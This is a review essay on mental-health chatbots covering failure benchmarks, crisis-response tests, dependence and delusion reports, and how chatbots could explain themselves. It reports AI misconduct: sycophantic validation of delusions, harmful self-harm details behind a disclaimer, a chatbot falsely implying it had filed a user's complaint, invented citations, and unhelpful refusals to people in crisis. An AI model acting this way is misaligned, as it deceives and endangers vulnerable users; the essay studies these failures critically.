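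The 13 ratings of chatbot failures mostly rose and fell together. A single factor accounted for 62% of the variation, so a chatbot that reinforced false beliefs also tended to be sycophantic and to support risky actions. A second factor, accounting for 8.5%, separated conversations with problems of dependence, avoidance or reassurance from those with stigma or harm to others. This means the two kinds of harm are partly distinct, but it doesn't show that reducing one increases the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low on all the ratings, including with users who sought dependence, so any trade-off is probably avoidable.

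#### What the scores leave out

The simulated user was trying to cause a failure, and as the University of Oxford notes in its account of the study, the results do not estimate how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use. The paper calls them a "risk floor", which seems to me the wrong phrase for a test designed to provoke failures. The researchers also reached the models through a programming interface, without the instructions, memory and safety software that companies add to their consumer products. Those additions could make the replies better or worse.

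### Replies to people in crisis

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) tested how five models reply to a single message from someone who may be in crisis. They drew about 2,000 messages from public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. A model sorted these into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts, or marked them as no crisis. Each of the five models then answered every message three times, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience helped write.

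| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column of percentages makes the models look safer than they are, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The self-harm column is more relevant to someone at risk, and it shows a very large gap between the best and worst models. Most of the five models are small or fast versions that companies sell cheaply, and all five have stronger successors.

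GPT-4o mini scored its own replies along with the others, but it does not seem to have favoured its own, since they had the lowest average score of the five. Its scores fell within one point of an expert's 84% of the time, while two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time.

In their harmful replies, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often opened with a short warning or a suggestion to contact a professional, then gave detailed instructions. This may be worse than giving the instructions alone, because the warning makes the reply look responsible. GPT-4o mini tended instead to tell people that it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed. That reply contains nothing dangerous, but it could easily feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts.

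All five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information that a person in danger might want. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that models answered some of these questions factually even though they could label the same messages as signs of crisis when asked to classify them, so a failure to recognize risk does not fully explain the problem.

### VERA-MH and the question that chatbots don't ask

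A good clinician often follows up a message with questions, which single-message exchanges leave out. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the American mental health company Spring Health, examines this follow-up in simulated conversations about suicide risk. It checks whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. A judge model gives the chatbot one of three grades on each of the five: good practice, imperfect but unlikely to do harm, or "high potential for harm". It can also mark any of the five as irrelevant to the conversation.

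*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the automated judge with human clinicians on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Three clinicians rated each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. Agreement between the judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 when the judge used GPT-4o, and between 0.77 and 0.82 when it used three other models.

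In 53% of the clinicians' ratings, the chatbot failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 15%, it did not point the user to a specific 24-hour crisis service. It ignored a sign of risk altogether in only 1.5%. Clinicians also noted potential harm in 10% of ratings because the chatbot had diagnosed the user, and in 3.7% because it had shared information about possible suicide methods.

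These chatbots usually noticed that something was wrong and responded to it, but often without finding out how serious it was, which determines the right response. Someone with a passing dark thought may want to talk, while someone in immediate danger needs another person with them.

#### How much to trust the judge

Clinicians' consensus identified 106 instances with high potential for harm, and the four judges each caught between 82 and 90 of them. A developer who relied on one of these judges alone would miss roughly one in five. A judge's alpha of 0.81 is not the share of dangerous replies it catches.

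Clinicians agreed far better in VERA-MH than in SIM-VAIL, and I think the method explains most of the difference. SIM-VAIL asked doctors for one overall rating of an isolated exchange. VERA-MH gave its clinicians a form with 30 specific items, trained them to use it, and gave them feedback between batches. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as did the researchers. Their agreement shows that people can apply the form consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would have written the same form or that a chatbot with good ratings prevents suicides. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' writing 2.9 out of 5.

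In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the test, with 100 personas instead of 10, which they used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. The judge now works through up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, and each answer determines which question comes next. The personas mainly reflect people in the United States, and the test exists only in English. Belli and colleagues warn against translating it automatically, partly because people hint at suicide differently in different languages.

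Once a fixed set of test messages is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not, and good scores no longer reliably show how well a chatbot performs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about fixed prompts in general. Generating new conversations each time also helps VERA-MH reduce this problem, but the personas stay the same, so a developer could still tune a chatbot to them.

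### What happens to real users

All of these tests grade what a chatbot writes. A simulation can't show whether a user would ignore a bad reply, laugh at it or act on it. Diel and colleagues looked for evidence about people and found little that could settle this. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to prepared messages and only two analysed conversations between patients and chatbots. One survey suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content.

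#### Dependence

Emotional dependence has attracted more research on actual users, accounting for 36 of the 119 articles. In interviews about the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, users described something like grief for a dead friend, and some had tried to recreate their companion in another app.

Surveys repeatedly find that people who depend on chatbots are more likely to be lonely, anxious or depressed. This could mean that chatbots make people lonelier or that lonely people turn to chatbots, and the better studies tend to support the second explanation. One followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

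A chatbot may still harm someone who started using it because of loneliness. They may find it harder to stop, or they may put off calling a friend. The measures of dependence are also weak. In one study, 76% of 1,000 users showed mild to moderate dependence, but researchers in this field often borrow questions from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has properly checked these against clinical assessments. Some scales don't separate relying on a chatbot for homework from relying on it for affection.

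#### Delusions

The evidence on delusions is even thinner. Diel and colleagues found seven articles, six of which were conceptual. The seventh tested models with simulated users and found that the models were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user expressed it subtly.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, have since analysed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the reports through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected person and the rest from relatives, partners, friends and others. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the reports.

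Clinicians read each report and judged that 102 clearly described delusions. In 50 of these, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones. This would fit with sycophancy, since flattery suits a belief that one has made a great discovery. Many reports described severe consequences: 57% mentioned isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

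These accounts are worth taking seriously as warnings, but they can't show how common such harm is. People came to the website because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, and nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble. The accounts also can't show that chatbots caused the harm. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, and the family may then notice the chatbot first. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 6% mentioned a psychotic disorder.

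The questions probably shaped some of the answers. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether they had said the AI was conscious. Isolation was the most common outcome, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among people with delusions. The clinicians agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions.

The timing is weak evidence in the other direction. In reports that gave a date, the harm had usually begun between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. However, chatbot use was also growing quickly, and Morrin and colleagues say that this alone might explain the pattern. To get stronger evidence, researchers would need to follow a large group of users over time and record their conversations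 and health, preferably starting before anyone became ill.

### The evidence that chatbots help

Diel and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of benefit, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). They randomised 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of the chatbot Therabot or to a waiting list.

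Among participants with depression, scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list, a substantial difference that remained four weeks later. Anxiety and concerns about weight and body shape also improved more with Therabot. Participants rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

I think this is good evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help some people in the short term. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet. The trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something attentive to talk to. Clinicians were also available to correct Therabot, and the trial excluded people with mania or psychosis, the conditions where SIM-VAIL found the highest concern.

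The trial of Woebot's generative version had a stronger comparison, a rule-based Woebot, but it did not focus on symptoms, so it adds little evidence on whether they improve.

The harms and the benefits can therefore both be real. We can infer little from Therabot's results about someone who talks to an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot every night during a manic episode, or from the 185 reports about someone with moderate depression who uses Therabot for a month.

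### Which failures the three requirements would prevent

Explanation, cultural sensitivity and context-awareness would help with some of these failures but do little about others. Deciding which ones they would help with involves some guesswork, because apart from the rewriting experiments in SIM-VAIL, the studies mostly measured failures rather than testing remedies.

| Failure | Which requirement might help | What else it needs |
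|---|---|---|
| Stigma about a diagnosis | Cultural sensitivity, where attitudes differ between communities | Training and tests that cover many diagnoses |
| Generic advice | Context-awareness and cultural sensitivity | Perhaps nothing |
| Support for a harmful plan | Context-awareness, if earlier messages show how unwell the user is | Willingness to disagree |
| Not asking about suicide | Context-awareness and cultural sensitivity, when the hint is indirect | A habit of asking directly |
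| Dangerous information | Context-awareness, when the question is ambiguous | Refusal, and a route to human help |
| Reinforcing a delusion | Cultural sensitivity, to recognise beliefs that a community shares | Gentle doubt, and a route to care |
| Emotional dependence | Explanation, if it makes clear what the program is | Limits on intimacy, and encouragement to see other people |

Context-awareness and cultural sensitivity might each help with four of the seven failures. SIM-VAIL gives the best reason for wanting context-awareness, which is that the same reassurance can be kind to one person and reinforce another's compulsion. But information alone is not enough, since a sycophantic model that knows more about a user's delusion can agree with more of it. The chatbots in SIM-VAIL had the earlier messages and still often became more concerning as the conversation went on.

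Cultural sensitivity matters most when a chatbot has to interpret what a user says. A user who reports hearing from a dead relative may be describing a symptom or an ordinary part of mourning in their community. The chatbot could insult the user by treating this as illness, but a psychotic person could go without help if it treats every such report as custom.

Explainability would have prevented fewer of these failures than cultural sensitivity or context-awareness. Dangerous information is still dangerous when a chatbot clearly explains why it gave it. The most promising use of explanation is to accompany direct questions about suicide, which chatbots often fail to ask. A user who has written only about being tired may be startled by such a question, and the chatbot could say that it asks because exhaustion after a loss sometimes comes with suicidal thoughts. This would be a good explanation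 only if it were the chatbot's real reason for asking.

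## What it means for a chatbot to explain itself

A demand for explainability is vague unless it specifies who the explanation is for and what it should explain. Suppose a chatbot asks a user about her sleep and later flags her as possibly depressed. She may want to know why it asked about her sleep. A clinician reading the record may want to know what she wrote that led to the flag, and a developer may want to know which part of the software produced it. An answer that satisfies one of them can be useless to the other two.

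Research on mental health software has often left explainability undefined. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) examined 15 original studies that claimed to offer explainable AI, mostly for analysing brain scans and surveys. Eight of the 15 did not define the term. Only three of the eight brain-scan studies checked, even partially, whether people could use the explanations.

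### Five kinds of explanation

| What the user learns | Example |
|---|---|
| That the speaker is a machine | "I'm an AI program, not a person." |
| What the service can and cannot do | "I can take you through some CBT exercises. I can't diagnose you or phone anyone for you." |
| Why it asked or suggested something | "I'm asking about sleep because it often changes in depression." |
| What evidence lies behind a judgement of risk | "You've told me three times this week that nothing matters." |
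| How the model works inside | An account of the computations that turned the user's words into the reply |

Users need to be told when they are talking to an AI because they can't reliably work it out for themselves. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports that even licensed clinicians did no better than chance at guessing whether an AI or an expert had written a piece of psychological advice. Finding out later can be painful for users. In interviews for *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, one participant compared an undisclosed AI to a cardboard cutout and asked "how much more alone can you feel in a moment". Even after disclosure, a user still doesn't know what the chatbot is for or why it has just asked about her sleep.

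Some health chatbots already give reasons for their questions. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* describes one that used verified medical information to explain each question it asked and each diagnosis it raised.

Evidence for a judgement is harder to present well. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* gives the example of software that tells a patient that sleep patterns accounted for 60% of a depression prediction. The figure is the sleep data's contribution to a score, but a patient could take it to mean that bad sleep caused 60% of the depression.

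*Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in which 32 young people in Australia tried a chatbot called Mia. Participants liked being able to trace its reasoning from what they had typed to what it recommended, because this let them judge whether it had understood them. The revised version lists the information it has about the user, what it is exploring, and its working assumptions.

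An account of the model's inner workings is the most technical kind. Joyce and colleagues would call a model understandable if it is both transparent and interpretable. It is transparent if its inputs, and the features it builds from them, correspond to something a clinician would recognise. It is interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions: someone can describe the computation, its internal weights have a clinical meaning, or a person can change the inputs and see how the output changes. A simple statistical formula can meet all three:

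P(depression) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × sleep problems + c × low mood))

Anyone who knows the formula can tell from the coefficient b how much sleep problems raise the estimate. A language model has billions of weights, and a clinician could say what hardly any of them mean, so in practice people mostly have to change the input and see how the output changes.

A chatbot can explain some things about itself but not others. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) tested the four most popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's GPT store in June 2024, playing two invented patients with depression. All four chatbots explained their purpose every time. Three always made clear that they were not human, while the fourth did so in only half of its conversations. None gave information about its training data. Two had "CBT" in their names, which described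 the service clearly but misleadingly, because the researchers saw no CBT techniques in the conversations.

### User-level explainability

*A review of the explainability and safety of conversational agents* (2023) focuses on the explanations that users need. It defines user-level explainability as an AI system's ability to explain a decision or prediction to users who ask, so that they can follow the logic. The explanation should also contain traceable links to real-world things and definitions, such as a symptom on a clinical questionnaire. "I asked because it seemed relevant" would not meet this standard, because it gives a reason without such a link.

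The review contrasts user-level explainability with tools made for developers, such as LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input based on how much each part adds to different combinations of the others.

Suppose a classifier normally gives messages a depression score of 0.3, but gives 0.7 to "I'm tired all the time. I lost my job in March." SHAP might attribute 0.2 of the increase to "tired", 0.1 to "lost my job" and 0.1 to "March". This would be valuable to a developer, since the name of a month should not matter, but the user would learn very little. She already knows that she wrote "tired" and wants to know why it matters.

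The review's main proposal is to tie a chatbot's questions to clinical sources such as the PHQ-9. Its example is a message from someone disheartened by long unemployment. Woebot, Wysa and ChatGPT all replied without connecting the person's situation to symptoms, and some of their questions assumed a problem, such as anxiety, without any clinical basis. The review presents ALLEVIATE as a better approach. This chatbot links what the user mentions to entries in databases of symptoms, disorders and medicines. The links help it choose the next question, and clinicians can inspect them. The comparison uses a few selected exchanges with 2023 systems, so it illustrates the idea well but can't show how often any of these chatbots asks a poor question.

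An explanation based on a clinical source is not necessarily useful. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case, based on studies of older adults. Margaret, 72, uses a health app that advises her to raise something with her doctor. She asks what she said that was worrying. The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91, and that her medication adherence score was 61%. This is all accurate. Margaret reads it twice, puts the phone down and says nothing at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai argue that the app should have explained in stages and checked whether she understood.

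The words "when they ask" are also a weakness in the review's definition. A user may not know that she can ask, or may be too embarrassed to. For sensitive questions, it would be better for the chatbot to give a short reason without waiting to be asked.

### One question about sleep

A user writes that she is always tired and lost her job in March. The chatbot asks, "In the past two weeks, have you had trouble sleeping, or slept much more than usual?" It adds, "I'm asking because tiredness and changes in sleep are both on a standard questionnaire for depression. They can have other causes too, so tell me if something else is keeping you awake."

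The first added sentence names a source she could look up. The second limits what her answer can show and gives her an easy way to correct the chatbot. When she replies that the baby wakes every two hours, the chatbot could ask whether she sleeps when someone else looks after the baby, and explain that people with depression often lie awake even when they can rest.

The PHQ-9 would be a poor guide if the chatbot just added up her answers. Tiredness and sleep problems are separate items, each worth up to 3 points. If the baby causes both nearly every day, she scores 6, which is in the mild range, even without any low mood. A link to the questionnaire shows where the question came from, but the chatbot still has to interpret her answer.

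A clinician can write the reason for each question into a scripted chatbot in advance. A language model generates "I'm asking because" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the reason it gives can sound plausible without being what led to the question.

### The argument for a higher standard in distress

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that people in severe distress need better explanations than other chatbot users do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

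1. Severe distress makes it harder to weigh new information and easier to act on it as an instruction.
2. Chatbots seem authoritative.
3. People start using them for mental health without the introduction that a therapist would give.
4. A distressed user is therefore more likely to obey a bad reply than to question it.
5. So chatbots need to meet a higher standard of interpretability when people use them for mental health support.

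#### Does distress make people easier to mislead?

Pendse and colleagues cite research on acute stress, on how anxious people use advice, and on suggestibility under interrogation. Together, these studies make the first premise plausible, but they were not about chatbots, and distress takes many forms. Pendse and colleagues also cite evidence that distressed people notice more threats and interpret neutral information negatively. Someone in that state might completely distrust a chatbot's reassurance, and someone with paranoid beliefs might take a long explanation as proof of a plot. The research supports taking extra care with distressed users, but it doesn't show that they are all more obedient.

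#### Do chatbots seem authoritative?

Some users think so. Pendse and colleagues quote one from an interview study who said of a chatbot's advice, "it's pure science". Experimental results are more mixed.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. When the label mentioned AI, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* also found that people rated advice as modestly more credible when it supposedly came from a nurse, but their ratings depended more on whether the advice fitted what they already expected.

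The result changes when people hold a conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between those who talked to ChatGPT (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40).

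The human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525, so we can't infer from the ratings how a chatbot would compare with a therapist. Chatbot advice may also still influence people despite this result. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, and another in which participants were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

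Most likely, the label "AI" gives a chatbot little authority, but a long, fluent and agreeable conversation can give it some. ChatGPT affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and people who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative. But none of these experiments selected people in severe distress, so the second premise has the least support for the people the argument is about.

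#### Do users arrive unprepared?

Therapists often begin with role induction, which prepares a client for treatment. Hopkins Guides' *Role Induction* describes it as clarifying each person's role and explaining the reasons for the treatment, the process and the expected outcome. A therapist may also explain the limits of confidentiality before the client discloses anything sensitive, and what to do if the sessions aren't helping.

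General-purpose chatbots mostly don't explain when a conversation has shifted to mental health support. In one interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, none of the participants had first used a chatbot for mental health, and several had started with help in programming. A person can go from fixing a spreadsheet to discussing a divorce in the same window without being told that the task has changed.

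The premise is less true of purpose-built chatbots. The 2017 version of Woebot compared itself to a self-help book on the first day, and the therapy chatbots that Sobowale and Humphrey tested all stated their purpose. The argument is therefore strongest for general-purpose chatbots, which are the ones most people use.

There is good evidence that role induction helps in human therapy. *Role Induction* (2023), a book chapter that pools 17 experiments with adult clients, found that it reduced dropout and improved outcomes at the end of treatment, but not midway through. A client who has agreed to see a therapist may listen to such an introduction more patiently than someone who opens an app at night, so a chatbot's version would need its own trials.

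#### Does a higher standard follow?

Even if all three premises are true, more explanation could make things worse. If users defer to a chatbot because it sounds knowledgeable, a well-written reason may make them defer more. Pendse and colleagues recognise this risk, and cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability tested whether people could understand the results. They therefore don't think giving users more information is enough, and want chatbots to encourage users to question replies.

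### Reflective interpretability

Pendse and colleagues call their standard reflective interpretability. It has three parts:

- Users can actively make sense of how the chatbot produced its replies.
- Users know the fixed limits of the support, including what triggers those limits.
- The design encourages users to reflect on replies and interpret them in ways that support their long-term wellbeing.

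They avoid the word "explainability". In their view, an explanation makes the user a passive recipient of knowledge from an authority, whereas therapy treats people as experts on their own lives who work out what their experiences mean. A CBT therapist who announced the correct interpretation of a situation would be doing the client's work for them.

This is a good reason to be careful with explanations of the user, such as "You're tired because you're depressed," but a much weaker objection to a chatbot explaining its own behaviour. "I asked about sleep because it can change in depression" leaves the user free to decide what her tiredness means. The first part of reflective interpretability even requires this kind of explanation. The two approaches differ mainly in the third part, which requires more than an accurate reason.

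Pendse and colleagues make four design proposals, each borrowed from an existing form of care.

**Role induction** would begin when the chatbot detects that a conversation has turned to mental health. The chatbot would describe its role and limits, the kinds of data it learned from and how it forms replies, then ask what kind of support the user wants. The program would keep the user's answer in the model's instructions for the rest of the conversation.

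**Prosocial advance directives** come from crisis care, where people write down how they want to be treated if they become very unwell. Users who opted in would describe their warning signs, what helps them, and whom they trust. If a user's messages later showed signs of psychosis, the chatbot could suggest calling someone they had named, such as a sister, and remind them that this was their own idea.

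**Intervention titration** imitates how a psychiatrist adjusts a drug and its dose based on the patient's reports. The chatbot would regularly ask what is helping, and could show how the same conversation might have gone under a different kind of therapy. Users now often discover what works by trial and error. One user outside the United States felt the chatbot talked like someone from California.

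**Mechanisms for recourse** would let users report a harmful conversation to a team that investigates and tells them what went wrong. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. He tried to report this through the chatbot, which gave the false impression that it had filed a report. When he contacted OpenAI's support team, he received standard replies about personalisation settings and AI errors.

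Role induction would give users explanations before a conversation, and recourse would do so afterward. The other two would mostly give users more control, which may be just as valuable. Pendse and colleagues have not tested any of the four. They suggest measuring whether such features increase people's sense of agency without making them less willing to seek support.

### Human therapists are opaque too

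It may seem unfair to expect software to explain itself when people often can't. Therapists act partly on intuition, and like everyone else they can give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they did. Pendse and colleagues describe clients who feel they don't know the rules of therapy, and patients who leave hospital without understanding why they were detained. Sobowale and Humphrey contrast chatbots with human therapists, who can explain their reasoning, but this is too generous to therapists if it implies that their explanations are always right.

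One reply is that therapy clients have other protections. A therapist has training, a licence and a professional body that hears complaints, and a client who feels misunderstood can raise it the next week with someone who remembers the conversation. Poulsen and colleagues found that young people expected more of chatbots than of clinicians, even though they knew clinicians make mistakes. The researchers suggest that people expect machines to be precise, and that a relationship with a therapist makes errors easier to forgive and repair.

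The objection does succeed against demands for a complete account of a model's inner workings, since no therapist can say which neurons led to a question. But therapists can say who they are, what they offer, why they are asking and what worries them, and it is reasonable to expect the same from a chatbot. If human care sometimes fails to provide these explanations, that is a reason to improve it.

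### Explanations can burden a person in crisis

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, define a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope. They surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone. If a page of disclosures drives such a person away, they may have nobody else to talk to that night.

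The premise about distress strengthens this objection, because if a person in crisis struggles to process new information, a long explanation gives them more to process. Some explanations could also cause harm. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Pendse and colleagues warn that users might feel manipulated if they read there that the next step is to "persuade the user to shift their beliefs". Some of the young people in Poulsen and colleagues' workshops worried that a discouraging forecast about their mental health could put them off seeking help, although most thought it wrong to withhold information.

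A chatbot can also harm users by not explaining itself. In the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues cite, users felt shocked and rejected when a safety feature suddenly cut off a topic, especially when they couldn't see why. Some then looked for ways around the safeguard, which can be very dangerous.

A sensible compromise is to keep explanations short and give most of them before a crisis. Most of Poulsen and colleagues' participants wanted brief answers by default, with more detail on request. A chatbot can describe its limits and ask about people the user trusts when the user first brings up mental health, which may be weeks before a crisis. During the crisis, one sentence is often enough: "I'm asking directly whether you're thinking about suicide because your answer changes what would help most right now."

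A chatbot should also explain why it suggests calling a helpline. The 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed regarded human connection as essential in a crisis, and helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call. But few people take up a referral given without context, and one young person in the Caring Contacts interviews said that automatic replies with a number to call didn't seem helpful. The chatbot could say that it can't check whether the user is safe or send anyone to help, and that a person on the helpline can talk with them about their safety and whether to send someone.

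## Whether the explanations are true and whether they help

Suppose a chatbot says, "I'm asking about sleep because you told me you're always tired." This explanation is plausible, since a therapist might ask for the same reason, but it is faithful only if it reports what produced the question. If the developer's instructions tell the model to go through the PHQ-9 in order, it would have asked about sleep, the third item, whatever the user had said, and the explanation would be false.

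A developer can test this by deleting the sentence about tiredness and running the model again. Because the program picks words partly at random, one run proves little, and the developer has to compare frequencies:

effect of tiredness = P(asks about sleep | message with "tired") − P(asks about sleep | message without it)

If the chatbot asks about sleep in 95 of 100 runs with the sentence about tiredness and 94 of 100 without it, the sentence had almost no effect on whether it asked. A large difference would show that the sentence mattered, but not that it mattered for the reason given. Even an experienced clinician can't tell whether the explanation is true just by reading it, because a false account of the model's behaviour can still be psychologically sound.

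Some useful explanations justify a chatbot's question without identifying what caused the model to ask it. For example, a chatbot that asks about sleep can explain that sleep often changes in depression. This is true regardless of why the chatbot asked. Most current methods are better at supplying such justifications than at finding causes.

### Links to questionnaires and criteria

The value of a link to a clinical questionnaire depends on which part of the system makes it. If ordinary software picks the next PHQ-9 item and the language model only rewords it in a friendly tone, then the explanation "this is one of nine standard questions about depression" must be true, and the developer can write it once and reuse it. If the model chooses its own question and adds the link afterwards, the questionnaire item may be real but have played no part in the choice.

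A chatbot's question can be correctly linked to a questionnaire item and still be worded inadequately. If a model rewrites the PHQ-9's sleep item as "Are you sleeping badly?", it leaves out the two-week period and the frequency, so the answer cannot be validly scored.

### Citations of retrieved text

When a chatbot retrieves passages from a library, the program can guarantee that a cited passage exists and was in the model's context window, but only if the program, not the model, prints the source. A model that writes its own citations can invent them, as ComPeer did.

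A chatbot's reply may not agree with the passage it cites. A user willing to compare the two can check this. A developer would have to remove the passage and run the model again to find out whether the passage influenced the reply at all.

*Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) describes a symptom chatbot that covers 14 conditions, including depression and anxiety disorders. It ranks the conditions by how closely the user's symptoms resemble each entry in its library, then displays the symptoms that matched. Because the ranking depends on the symptoms, this list is closer to a faithful explanation than most. The chatbot also offers written reasoning, but nothing in its design ensures that this reasoning reflects how the conditions were ranked.

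Seventeen physicians generally rated the system favourably, including on the plausibility of its early assessments. A physician can judge whether migraine fits a list of symptoms, but not whether the system would have ranked migraine first without those symptoms.

### A system that cites its evidence

*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) presents DSM5AgentFlow, a system that combines links and retrieval. It is named after the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. One language model plays a therapist and works through a 23-item screening questionnaire from the manual. Another plays a client with one of ten disorders and must not name the disorder. A third, the diagnostician, receives the transcript and the five most relevant passages from the DSM-5, then gives a diagnosis, a step-by-step rationale that should quote the client, and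 a treatment recommendation.

The researchers generated 8,000 conversations, 2,000 with each of four models. To judge transparency, they picked one transcript per model and counted the tags that marked symptoms and quotations. They also noted whether the diagnostician cited DSM-5 criteria and set out its reasoning in steps. The diagnosis score in this table (F1) is based on all 8,000 conversations. It combines the share of a model's diagnoses that were right with the share of cases it identified.

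| Model | Diagnosis score | Symptom tags | Client quotations | Cites criteria | Lists steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 77% | 11 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 73% | 29 | 0 | No | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65% | 4 | 0 | No | No |
| Mistral Saba | 63% | 7 | 2 | Yes | No |

Four transcripts out of 8,000 are too few to rank the models. More importantly, counting tags doesn't test whether the tagged statements are true, let alone whether they led to the diagnosis.

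An explanation can look transparent and still need a clinician to check it line by line, as does the QwQ answer that Ozgun and colleagues present as ideal. It cites three weeks of hearing voices, rules out drugs because of a normal toxicology result, quotes the client's doubts about the voices, and gives a provisional diagnosis of schizophreniform disorder. But the DSM-5 requires an episode of at least a month for that diagnosis, and QwQ labels the mood and drug criteria with the letters the manual uses for schizophrenia. The screening questionnaire doesn't ask for a toxicology result, so either the simulated client volunteered one or the diagnostician made it up. The published answer seems to be abridged, and the full version may deal with some of these problems.

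The system's other measure of explanation was no more reliable. A language model graded the conversations and diagnoses and gave Llama 4 an average above 4.2 out of 5 on every criterion, including how well it justified its diagnoses. But when the researchers read a Llama 4 transcript themselves, they called the result an "opaque black-box output".

Three of the four models scored below 3% on adjustment disorder, which is distress in response to an event such as a job loss. They often labelled it as depression. Someone like the user who lost her job in March could therefore receive the wrong diagnosis with her own words quoted in support, which would probably be harder to doubt than a wrong diagnosis alone.

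Ozgun and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real clients and that experts still need to review the rationales. They also say that nobody should use the system's output for clinical decisions.

### Highlighted words

Instead of asking a model for reasons, a developer can calculate which words raised a risk score. SHAP, the method that divides credit among the parts of an input, does this by hiding different combinations of words. Suppose a classifier gives a message these scores:

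| Words left visible | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither "tired" nor "goodbye" | 0.1 |
| Only "tired" | 0.2 |
| Only "goodbye" | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.7 |

The credit for "tired" is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when "goodbye" is already there:

credit = ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.2)] = 0.3

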